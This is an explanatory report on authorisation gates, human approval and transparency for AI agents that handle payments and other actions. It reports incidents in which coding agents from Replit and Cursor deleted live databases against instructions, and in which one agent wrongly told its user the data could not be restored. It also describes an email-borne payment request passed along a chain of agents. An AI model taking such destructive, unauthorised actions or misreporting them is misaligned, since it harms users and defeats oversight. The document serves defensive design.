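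A fraudster could take £24,000 a day for ten days without triggering either limit. The company can make this harder by adding up payments over 30 days for any account whose details have changed in the past month. Most established suppliers would notice no difference, and the fraudster's account would reach its limit on the second day.

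## How an authorisation gate works, from request to execution

The payments company requires a person's approval for any payment that brings the day's total to a supplier's account above £25,000. Suppose it owes a packaging supplier £38,200. The gate that holds this payment is ordinary software, and so is the executor, a short program that replaces the releasing agent and is now the only component with the company's bank key. The payment goes through seven steps.

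1. The preparing agent fills in a request with fixed fields for the supplier, account number, amount, order number and a unique request number. If it wrote free text instead, the gate would have to interpret the text, and persuasive wording could affect the result.
2. The gate compares the request with the company's rules and releases, refuses or holds it. Without this step, staff would have to look at all 10,000 daily payments or none of them.
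3. The gate shows the approver the request beside the account number in the supplier register and the price on the order. If the approver saw only a summary by the agent, they would be judging the agent's description of the payment.
4. The approver logs in and approves. The gate confirms that this person may approve such a payment. Without that check, anyone's "yes" would count. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent resumed work because another had posted "GO".
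5. The gate binds the approval to this request. Otherwise an agent could obtain approval for one payment and use it for another.
6. The executor confirms that the approval is genuine, current and unused, then sends the payment to the bank. If the agent had the bank key, it could skip the previous four steps.
7. The gate and the executor record the request, what the approver saw, the decision and the bank's reply in the audit log. Without these entries, nobody could tell whether a wrong payment was the fault of the agent, the approver or the executor.

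For the third step, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, warns against a prompt that reads only "Allow this action?". It recommends showing the approver the operation, its target and details, the sources that influenced it, and the authority the agent is using. The approver should also be able to edit the request or narrow its scope. An edited request is a new one, so the gate has to check it against the rules again.

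### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. He had declared a freeze on changes and instructed the agent not to proceed without human approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore an earlier version, but he recovered the data himself.

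In April 2026 a coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours. The agent also deleted the backups and afterwards "admitted" to breaking every safety rule it had, according to Notebookcheck. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data.

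An agent's own account of a mistake is weak evidence of why it happened, because the model writes the account afterwards and may produce one that is plausible but wrong. Replit's chief executive and Railway did, however, both confirm the deletions. Two cases are too few to show how often agents ignore instructions, but they confirm that a gate, like a partition, has to be outside the model.

Surapani and colleagues give a general reason for this. They consider training a useful first filter because it can make a model propose fewer unauthorised actions, but nobody can verify in advance that the model will comply with every possible input. Training also rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, such as finishing the task, and a model may learn to satisfy the measure in ways the designers would reject. The component trained to finish tasks should therefore not decide whether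 it has permission.

The PocketOS case shows why a gate must also cover every route to an action. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the company already had safeguards, but the agent took an older route that they did not cover. Customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a deletion by the older route took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) adds that the agent used a long-lived credential valid for the whole account.

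Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles include complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every resource. To follow it, a payments company has to list all the ways money can leave its account. If an employee's computer has a saved login for the bank's website, an agent with access to that computer can bypass the authorisation gate.

Replit separated customers' development databases from their live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Railway extended the 48-hour undo period to the older route. Neither company's announced fixes included an approval gate. For deletions, these fixes may be better than approval because they don't interrupt anyone. They would not help with a payment, which the company may be unable to recover.

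### Where to put the gate

A gate can be placed next to the model, in the software that coordinates several agents, around an individual tool, in front of an outside service, at the boundary of the agent's machine, or inside the service itself. Surapani and colleagues find a trade-off between these positions. A gate near the model has information about the agent's task, but the agent may be able to bypass it. A gate at the service is much harder to bypass, but it often receives only a valid credential, which doesn't show whose task the request serves.

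The company's gate is between its checking software and its bank, where the purchase order is still available. The bank can add a second barrier by refusing any single payment above £25,000 without the approver's digital signature. The bank does not have the order, but it would stop a large payment that had bypassed the company's gate.

### Tying the approval to one payment

To bind an approval, the gate can calculate a short code, *h*, from the details on the approver's screen:

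*h* = *H*(account, amount, order number, request number, expiry time).

*H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a code of fixed length. Changing one digit of the data produces a different code, and nobody has a practical way to find two sets of data with the same code. The approver's device signs *h* with a key that no agent can use. The executor then recalculates *h* from the payment it is about to send. If somebody has changed £38,200 to £83,200, the new code doesn't match the signed one and the executor refuses to pay.

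European payments law has a similar requirement, known as dynamic linking, in the same 2018 regulation as the €30 exemption. When a customer approves an online payment, the bank must show them the amount and the payee and produce an authentication code specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code, and the bank may accept each code only once. If a customer approves €120 for a plumber and malicious software substitutes another payee, the approval is no longer valid.

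The rule is looser for a batch of payments, where one code can cover the total amount and the list of payees. Read literally, the rule would let someone move money between payees in the batch without changing the total or the list. An approver at the payments company who signs 20 payments together should therefore sign a list that includes each amount.

Binding an approval to an action is harder when the action's effects depend on things that can change after approval. Suppose an approver allows an agent to delete all customer records marked "inactive". If another program marks 50,000 more records as inactive before the command runs, the same command will delete those too. The gate therefore has to bind the approval to a list of records as well as to the command. When the action is to run software, the gate can bind the approval to the exact file that will run.

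Binding guarantees only that the executor carries out what the approver saw, so it does not help when the supplier register itself is wrong.

### Expiry, withdrawal and unanswered requests

An approval can become outdated even if nobody changes the payment. The supplier might cancel the invoice an hour after the approval, or the finance director might pay it by hand. Surapani and colleagues call this authorisation decay. A time limit solves only part of the problem, because a task can end before its permission expires. They would also have the gate consider whether the task is still open, how many times the agent has used the permission, and whether anyone has withdrawn it.

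The company therefore makes each approval valid for one payment and only until 5 pm that day. The executor checks the order again just before paying. A much shorter limit would be safer in principle, but approvers would have to repeat decisions whenever the bank was slow. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many repeat requests lead people to grant broad permissions that the system saves.

An approver can withdraw an approval until the payment is made if the executor checks a list of withdrawn approvals before each payment. If the executor accepts any correctly signed approval without this check, a withdrawn approval remains usable until it expires. The company also needs to be able to suspend all of an agent's permissions at once, for example when a credential leaks or a supplier replaces the model.

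For some payments the company may want two approvers. The gate then has to confirm that two different people signed the same code and that neither created the request. Requiring a second approver makes delays more likely. If each approver is available within an hour 90% of the time, independently of the other, both are available 81% of the time. Naming three people and accepting signatures from any two raises this to about 97%.

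When nobody answers, the gate should keep the payment on hold. If silence counted as consent, a fraudster could get paid just by submitting an invoice on a public holiday. The company's gate sends the request to a deputy after two hours and cancels it at 5 pm, so the agent has to submit a new one the next day. This rule means some suppliers will be paid late.

With Railway's undo period, by contrast, a deletion becomes permanent unless someone objects within 48 hours. Treating silence as consent is safe only if somebody would notice the missing data in time. The 48 hours would have been ample for PocketOS, whose service had stopped working, but perhaps not for an archive that its owner opens once a year.

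### When agents instruct other agents

Suppose the finance director authorises a planning agent to pay one supplier up to £25,000 today. The planning agent asks a second agent to find the supplier's invoices, and the second agent asks a third to read one of them. Let *S*₀ be the set of actions that the director authorised, *S*₁ the set that the planning agent may carry out, and so on along the chain. Each agent may pass on some or all of its authority, but never more than it has:

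*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ *S*₃.

Under least privilege, the second agent gets no permission to pay, because it only has to read invoices.

Surapani and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its task was only to read. The finance agent has a valid payment credential, so the payment service accepts the instruction. Every credential in the chain is genuine, but the user never authorised a payment. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who has no right to it.

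One remedy is a credential that carries its own restrictions. Macaroons, a format that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2014, do this with a chain of codes:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, first restriction)
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, second restriction).

HMAC combines a key with a message to produce a code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. Only the payment service has the secret key *K*. The first restriction might be "this supplier only" and the second "read only". HMAC produces *s*₂ from the second restriction, using the previous code, *s*₁, as the key. An agent that receives *s*₂ and the list of restrictions can add a third, but it cannot remove the second, because that would require *s*₁. The service recalculates the whole chain from *K* and checks that the request obeys every restriction.

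This works only if the service can interpret the restrictions. It can enforce "read only", but not "do whatever is needed to sort out this supplier". Surapani and colleagues find the same weakness in the large cloud companies' access controls, which can limit the types of tool an agent may call but do not record which user's task justifies a particular call. Newer designs tie each credential to a single call and carry evidence of the whole chain. Surapani and colleagues call the agreement among these designs a "shared design intuition" from a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

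Narrowing each agent's permissions does not control totals either. If the planning agent passes its £25,000 limit to five other agents, they can spend £125,000 between them unless it divides the limit or they share one running total. Information is harder to limit in this way, because an agent allowed to read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts can infer relationships that no single source reveals. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on such combinations one of the main unsolved problems.

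### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Congress would give some of these ideas legal force for AI agents that act for consumers, such as those that shop or manage accounts online. Senator Mark Warner's office published a discussion draft of the bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, in June 2026. Warner introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

The draft would let users of online platforms with more than 50 million American customers appoint an agent to act for them. The user must authorise the agent in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", and the agent gets no greater access than the user has. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would have to ensure that users can easily withdraw the authority and that platforms are promptly told when they do. A platform "may" cut off an agent after its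 user withdraws consent, but would be obliged to do so only if the commission's rules required it.

The agent must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except for any the user has told it to delete. This exception protects the user's privacy but makes the records weaker than an audit log, because the user, who may be a party to a later dispute, can have entries removed.

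The draft also bars an agent from transferring its authority to another entity's AI system without the user's "express, specific, and revocable" authorisation, and the second system takes on the same duties as the first. This prevents a hidden handover to another company, but it does not explicitly require the second system to have less authority than the first. The wording could also be read as excluding transfers between agents that the same company operates, which will probably account for most delegation.

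The draft has no general rule requiring approval before each purchase. The user defines the agent's task in advance, and the agent acts within it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected. The bill as introduced does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. A gate that showed the user the hotel and price, and made their approval valid only for that hotel at that price, would prevent most disputes of this kind, but the user would have to approve or reject every booking.

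The bill would require agents to act in their users' interests. But Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that even willing companies can fully control their agents' behaviour or verify that the agents have stayed loyal. A limit on an agent's scope is easier to enforce than a duty of loyalty, because ordinary software can check it.

### Conditions that a high score cannot replace

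If the gate combines its checks on a payment into one score, it can release a payment that lacks a required approval. Suppose it gives 30 points for a registered supplier, 30 for an amount that matches the order, 20 for a familiar pattern of payments and 20 for a valid approval, and releases any payment with at least 80. A payment without approval can still reach 80 from the other three checks.

In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026) argues that such scores are unsuitable when a condition is mandatory. In Lavi's notation, *C*ᵢ(*a*) equals 1 if action *a* meets condition *i* and 0 if it does not. The gate should allow the action only if *C*ᵢ(*a*) = 1 for every *i*. When a condition fails, the gate can wait, request more information or pass the decision to a person, but other evidence cannot make up for the failure.

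Lavi offers a proof that a weighted score cannot replace a list of required conditions. The proof assumes that an action can fail one required condition and still reach the pass mark on its other points. That is possible with a pass mark of 80 but not with one of 100, where a payment needs every point and the score gives the same results as the list. In general, condition *k* is indispensable whenever the maximum points for all the others add up to less than the pass mark. Lavi classes such a score as a set of hard constraints, which makes the theorem close to true by definition. The theorem is still a useful warning, because a designer who adjusts weights to reduce false alarms could make an essential condition optional without noticing.

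If a gate requires every condition to hold, the conditions need to be few and reliable, because any one of them can wrongly stop a good payment. If a gate has six conditions and each wrongly fails 1% of good payments, independently of the others, the gate will stop nearly 6% of them. For the payments company, that would be almost 600 a day.

Some conditions are also matters of degree. Lavi's main example is a platform that suspends a user's account because of a high score for suspicious behaviour, without "sufficient contextual verification". Somebody has to decide how much verification is sufficient, and the software that applies their decision may well use another score. If the account's owner is defrauding other users, further checks give them more time to continue.

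Surapani and colleagues combine fixed checks with a risk score. The fixed checks enforce conditions that nobody may waive, and the score determines whether an action that passes them needs further approval or closer logging. The score can add a check when the risk is high, but it can never remove one. At the payments company, software can establish almost without error whether an approval is genuine, unexpired, unused and bound to the right amount and account, so these are fixed checks. Whether a payment looks unusual for a supplier is a matter of judgement, so it is part of the score.

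## How often human approvers catch a bad action

The payments company's gate checks that an approval is genuine, unexpired and bound to the right payment, but not whether the approver was right to give it, so a mistaken approval can still pass.

### Two error rates

An approver refuses a share *d* of bad actions and wrongly refuses a share *f* of good ones. A perfect approver would have *d* = 1 and *f* = 0. Someone who approves everything without looking has both equal to 0.

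If *p* is the share of bad actions among all requests, then the share of requests that are bad and still get through is

*p*(1 − *d*).

The share that are good but wrongly refused is (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose the payments company required human approval for all 10,000 of its daily payments, and one payment in 1,000 was bad. With *d* = 0.7, the approvers would refuse seven of the ten bad payments each day and let three through. If they also refused 1% of the good payments, they would block about 100 good payments a day, and only about one refusal in 15 would be correct.

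A second approver would help to the extent that the two approvers notice different things. If each catches 70% of bad payments (*d* = 0.7), then by the formula for two checkers, 0.9 bad payments a day get past both when their misses are independent, and 1.7 when their misses have a correlation of 0.4.

The share of requests someone approves is a poor guide to *d*. The approvers in this example catch 70% of bad payments and approve 98.9% of requests, while approvers who never read anything would approve 100%. Measuring *d* requires knowing which requests were bad.

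### What users of coding agents approve

In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%.

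Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a careful user would have approved nearly all of them. The later post also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, so they do push back on some requests. But many had reduced or switched off the prompts for individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

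Anthropic also measured *d* directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 refused the command, so *d* was 13.6%. It was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

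A classifier, a language model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, which probably made them less careful, but knowing they were under evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product, which customers will like more if it interrupts them less, and it did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. These doubts may not matter much, because the testers caught so few dangerous commands that developers who caught them three times as often would still have missed more than half.

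Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved commands by hand and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. For those users, software now makes most of the decisions a person used to make. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

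The earlier post reports both error rates for a previous version of the classifier. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. A fast first filter caught 93.4% of the bad actions but also stopped 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecked everything the filter had stopped. After both stages, *f* was 0.4%, but *d* had fallen to 83%. The figure for *d* is imprecise because it is based on only 52 bad actions.

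In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users who approve actions themselves have an advantage here, because they know what they meant. The experiment with planted commands did not measure this advantage, since those commands were dangerous whatever the tester had asked for.

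### Experiments on following AI advice

Automation bias has long been documented outside computing. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. Recent experiments have tested chatbot users for the same tendency.

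*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In the paper's first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and to confidently give the obvious wrong answer to others.

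People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they rejected its wrong answers 20.2% of the time (roughly *d*) and its correct answers 7.3% of the time (roughly *f*). People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with a chatbot were also more confident than those without, although about half of its answers were wrong.

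An approver at the payments company has an easier task than Shaw and Nave's participants because comparing an account number with the supplier register takes no insight. But bad payments are harder to catch because they are rare, perhaps one in 1,000 requests, while the participants got bad advice about half the time.

Because AI advice is often right, experimenters find it difficult to distinguish reasonable trust from blind deference. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) addresses this by using questions that its language model nearly always got wrong. Access to the model's advice still made people less willing to say they did not know, even when they were rewarded for accuracy. This matters for authorisation because an approver who is unsure should hold the request and ask somebody.

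The table applies the measured rates to 10,000 payments a day, ten of them bad. Rates from coding and puzzles would not carry over exactly to invoices, so the results indicate only the scale of the problem.

| Approver | *d* | *f* | Bad payments let through a day | Good payments refused a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers in the example above | 70% | 1% | 3 | 100 |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% | Not reported | 8.6 | Unknown |
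| Shaw and Nave's participants | 20.2% | 7.3% | 8 | 729 |
| Anthropic's earlier classifier, first filter only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 0.7 | 849 |
| Anthropic's earlier classifier, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 1.7 | 40 |

### Whether a person improves on the machine

Adding a person might make decisions worse if software catches more bad actions than people do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an approver does.

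People with AI help did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. When the AI alone was better than the person, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI, and when the person was better, they did 0.46 better than the person.

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, and people were right 55% of the time. Together they scored 69%, so adding people made the decisions worse. When identifying birds in the same experiment, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

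Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, the combinations did worse by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so individual numbers may be wrong. But the pattern matches that of the earlier review, which covered almost none of the same studies.

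These averages count every error equally, which makes them an imperfect guide to authorisation. An approver who can only refuse cannot cause a bad payment that the agent did not request. The harm the approver can do is to stop good ones. If *L* is the loss from a bad action and *G* the cost of wrongly stopping a good one, then, leaving aside the approver's wages, approval does more good than harm when

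*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*.

With *p* = 0.001, *d* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.01, this holds if a bad payment costs more than about 14 times as much as delaying a good one. That is likely if the payment goes to a fraudster, but a spam filter's mistakes may not be that much worse than a delay. A human approver could therefore lower the share of correct decisions and still be worth having where the worst mistakes do great harm.

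The bird result suggests choosing approvers who know something the system does not. A manager who ordered the goods may remember that half of them never arrived, while a clerk who sees only the same invoice as the agent has much less to add.

### Why approvers miss rare errors

Approvers learn from experience, and a quick approval usually turns out to be right. If one payment in 1,000 were bad, someone who reviewed 100 a day would see a bad one about every ten working days, and would be right 99.9% of the time even if they approved every payment. A wrongly approved payment also looks like any other until a supplier complains, perhaps weeks later, so until then the approver has no sign that their attention has slipped.

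People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are looking for it. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for tools in images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

A high volume of requests makes this worse because approvers can give less attention to each one. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits this explanation, although testers may also have become more trusting as harmless prompts accumulated. Either way, a company that requires approval for minor actions could weaken its review of major ones, because the same people may be less attentive or more trusting by the time they reach an important request.

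Time is a more basic limit on what approvers can catch. An approver who has ten seconds cannot do a check that takes a minute, such as comparing an invoice with an order and the register. The Financial Times column makes this point about military targeting, where software can cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or seconds. A person may still approve the strike but have no time to check whether the target is correct.

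The experimental evidence on speed is mixed. In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit reduced the share of puzzles people solved without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Most of them followed the wrong answers even without a limit, so giving approvers more time may achieve little unless something prompts them to use it.

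An agent might also argue persuasively for a bad request, and Anthropic's classifier did worse when it could read the agent's messages and tool call results.

### False assurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He finds that these policies assume people can do this effectively, although the evidence suggests they cannot. Green thinks ineffective approval can do harm.

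He also argues that when the public objects to a faulty or controversial algorithm, an agency can reply that a human makes the final decision. That reassurance makes the algorithm easier to adopt without fixing its faults. If it then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Suppose a benefits office buys software that wrongly marks many claims as fraudulent, and gives each caseworker 80 claims a day to confirm. The office has complied with a rule requiring human review, but the review gives claimants little protection.

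Green would make the institution, rather than the individual official, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This resembles the proposal for legislatures to consent to major deployments, but it also requires agencies to show that the human approvers are effective.

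The experiments since 2021 have added support for the first part of Green's argument, that people are poor overseers. The claim that oversight rules help bad algorithms gain acceptance is harder to establish. A survey of policies shows what they require, but not how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they could not have promised human review. Some might have used it without review.

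A human approver can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the system and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor vessel, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored problems with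 the filters for weeks. Elish argues that the operators were blamed out of proportion to what they could control, though she does not claim they were blameless.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

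Approvers at the payments company could end up in a similar position. If they see only the agent's summary and have 30 seconds for each request, they may approve fraudulent payments without noticing, and the audit log will still name them as the approvers.

#### The case for keeping an approver

Defenders of human approval can reply that it at least makes somebody responsible. Without it, if a supplier's money went to a fraudster, the company might blame the agent, the agent's developer might say the company set it up badly, and the model's provider might say neither had followed its instructions. With approval, a named person has considered the particular request and can explain the decision. Knowing this may also make that person more careful.

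Elish objects to blame that does not match control, and organisations can bring the two closer together. The approver can answer for whether they looked at the evidence on the screen, while the employer should answer for what the screen showed, how many requests arrived and how much time the approver had. California's No Robo Bosses Act does something like this by requiring the employer, not its human reviewer, to prove that it followed the rules. An audit log that records the approver's workload and the time spent on each request could help an investigator distinguish a careless approver from an overloaded one.

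But making someone responsible is a different benefit from preventing harm. It helps the supplier who wants compensation for a lost payment much more than it helps someone injured by an irreversible action. For irreversible actions, the case for approval depends mainly on *d*.

### What makes approvers more effective

Paying people for accuracy while giving them immediate feedback has the clearest experimental support of the remedies proposed for weak review. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 238 people $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. A control group of 212 got neither. The group given money and feedback rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also rejected fewer of its correct answers (7.8% compared with 12.4%), so they had not just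 become more suspicious. Even so, they accepted most of the wrong answers, and because they received the money and the feedback together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

It is hard to give approvers immediate feedback in real work because nobody knows at the time which payments are bad. Seeded test cases solve this: the company mixes fake bad requests with real ones and tells the approver right after each fake one whether they caught it. Airports do this with X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to real scans. At the payments company, the gate would cancel every seeded request whatever the approver decided, much as Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw.

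Seeding also measures *d*. With five fake requests a day, the company would have 100 results after 20 working days. If its approvers caught 70 of them, their true catch rate for requests of that kind would probably be between about 61% and 79%. To estimate *f*, the company could re-examine the real requests that its approvers refused. The main difficulty is making the fakes resemble actual fraud. If they all contain a misspelled supplier's name, approvers will get better at noticing misspelled names. None of the experiments above tested whether seeding improves an approver's performance in the long run.

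Langer and colleagues suggest comparing several oversight designs, since the results may depend on the screen, the choice and training of staff, and working conditions such as shift length. They also ask how often such tests need repeating, for example after each system update or change of personnel. Results from an earlier model and earlier approvers may not apply well to the current ones.

The decline in Anthropic's study is a reason to send approvers fewer requests, but people cannot catch bad actions they do not see. If the gate holds a share *h* of all bad actions, approvers catch *h* × *d* of the total. The payments company's gate holds 320 payments a day. Suppose these include eight of the day's ten bad payments. Approvers who refuse 70% of those eight (*d* = 70%) would stop 5.6 bad payments a day. If the company sent all 10,000 payments for approval and *d* fell to 13.6%, they would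 stop only 1.4. Selective review is better here unless *d* stays above 56% when people review everything. It also raises the proportion of bad payments among the requests from one in 1,000 to one in 40, which should help approvers stay alert.

Another way to ask for approval less often is to have people approve whole plans instead of individual actions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual commands. People may read plans more carefully because plans are closer to what they want from the agent and because they see fewer of them. But users often reject a plan only because they would prefer a different one, so the 39% figure is not evidence that they would notice a dangerous plan. An agent may also depart from an approved plan, so a gate still has to check individual actions.

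Approvers probably need a reason to use the time they are given to decide. For instance, a gate could make the approver type in the last four digits of the account number from the supplier register before the "approve" button works. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) recommends features that make users pause and verify an answer, warnings when the AI is uncertain, and training for staff. Shaw and Nave's three experiments did not test any of these. Green considers measures such as having officials decide before they see the algorithm's advice and making them give written reasons, but he doubts they would be enough.

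Training has a better record in aviation, where pilots learn how automated systems fail and sometimes fly by hand to maintain their skills. But pilots are highly qualified and train for years, and few companies would invest as much in training someone who approves invoices.

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explaining the AI's reasoning nor stating its confidence made a significant difference. Their 2026 review, however, found that people gained more from AI that explained its reasoning, and that results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. These are associations across studies that differ in many other ways, so they do not show that adding an explanation would raise *d*. An explanation could also make a bad request more convincing. Dividing the work seems more promising for approval, because an approver who telephones the supplier gathers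 new evidence, which rereading the agent's reasoning would not provide.

Approvers also need the authority to refuse. In the payments company example with universal approval, wrong refusals produce about 100 complaints a day, while the seven frauds prevented produce none. A manager who sees only the complaints will press approvers to refuse less, which is easiest to do by checking less closely. *d* and *f* will then both fall, and the company's records will show faster payments and happier suppliers until a large fraud gets through. The company could protect its approvers by judging them on the seeded cases instead of on how quickly they clear the queue. The argument for this is good, but none of these experiments tested approvers under pressure from a manager to approve.

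## Algorithm transparency: what is disclosed, to whom, and with what effect

Approvers miss many bad actions, so people often discover harm only afterwards, and only if they can find out what the system did. Transparency rules are supposed to give them that information.

### Matching the disclosure to the reader

An organisation can disclose that it uses an AI system, the system's purpose and rules, its code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), test results, audit logs, or the reasoning a model writes before it acts. It can disclose any of these to the public, the people a decision affects, auditors and researchers, or regulators. Most combinations of information and audience serve at most one or two aims.

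| Aim | What to disclose | Recipient | What the recipient also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | That a system was used, and the facts or rule behind the outcome | The affected person | Someone with the power to change the decision |
| Debate whether a public body should use a system | Its use and purpose | The public | A say before deployment |
| Find discrimination | Test results for each group, with the underlying data | Auditors and researchers | Data on enough people in each group |
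| Check a developer's safety claims | Test methods and results, with access to the model | Auditors and regulators | Expertise and independence |
| Reproduce what a model did | Code, weights and the exact input | Auditors and researchers | Computers that can run the model |
| Trace a wrong action | The audit log | Auditors and regulators | Authority to question the people involved |
| Understand an agent's misbehaviour | Written reasoning, alongside the log | Auditors and regulators | Time, or software, to read it |

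If the payments company is late in paying a supplier, the supplier needs to know that a gate is holding the payment and whom to call. Disclosing the model's weights would not help. Publishing the whole audit log would provide this information, but it would also reveal every supplier's prices to its competitors.

### Why code and weights do not explain a decision

With ordinary software, the code can explain a decision. Anyone who reads the payments company's checking program can find the line that holds a payment when the account number differs from the register. A neural network, the type of program behind language models, has no such line. Its code describes only how to combine numbers. In a simple network, each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and calculates

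*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are weights and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same with *y*. Language models use more complicated layers and billions of weights. None of the weights has a label such as "account number", and each can affect many different outputs.

Researchers can still learn from published weights by running the model themselves and changing one part of the input at a time. For example, they could replace a supplier's English name with a Polish one and see whether the invoice-reading agent reports a problem more often. An increase would show that the name matters, but not how the model uses it.

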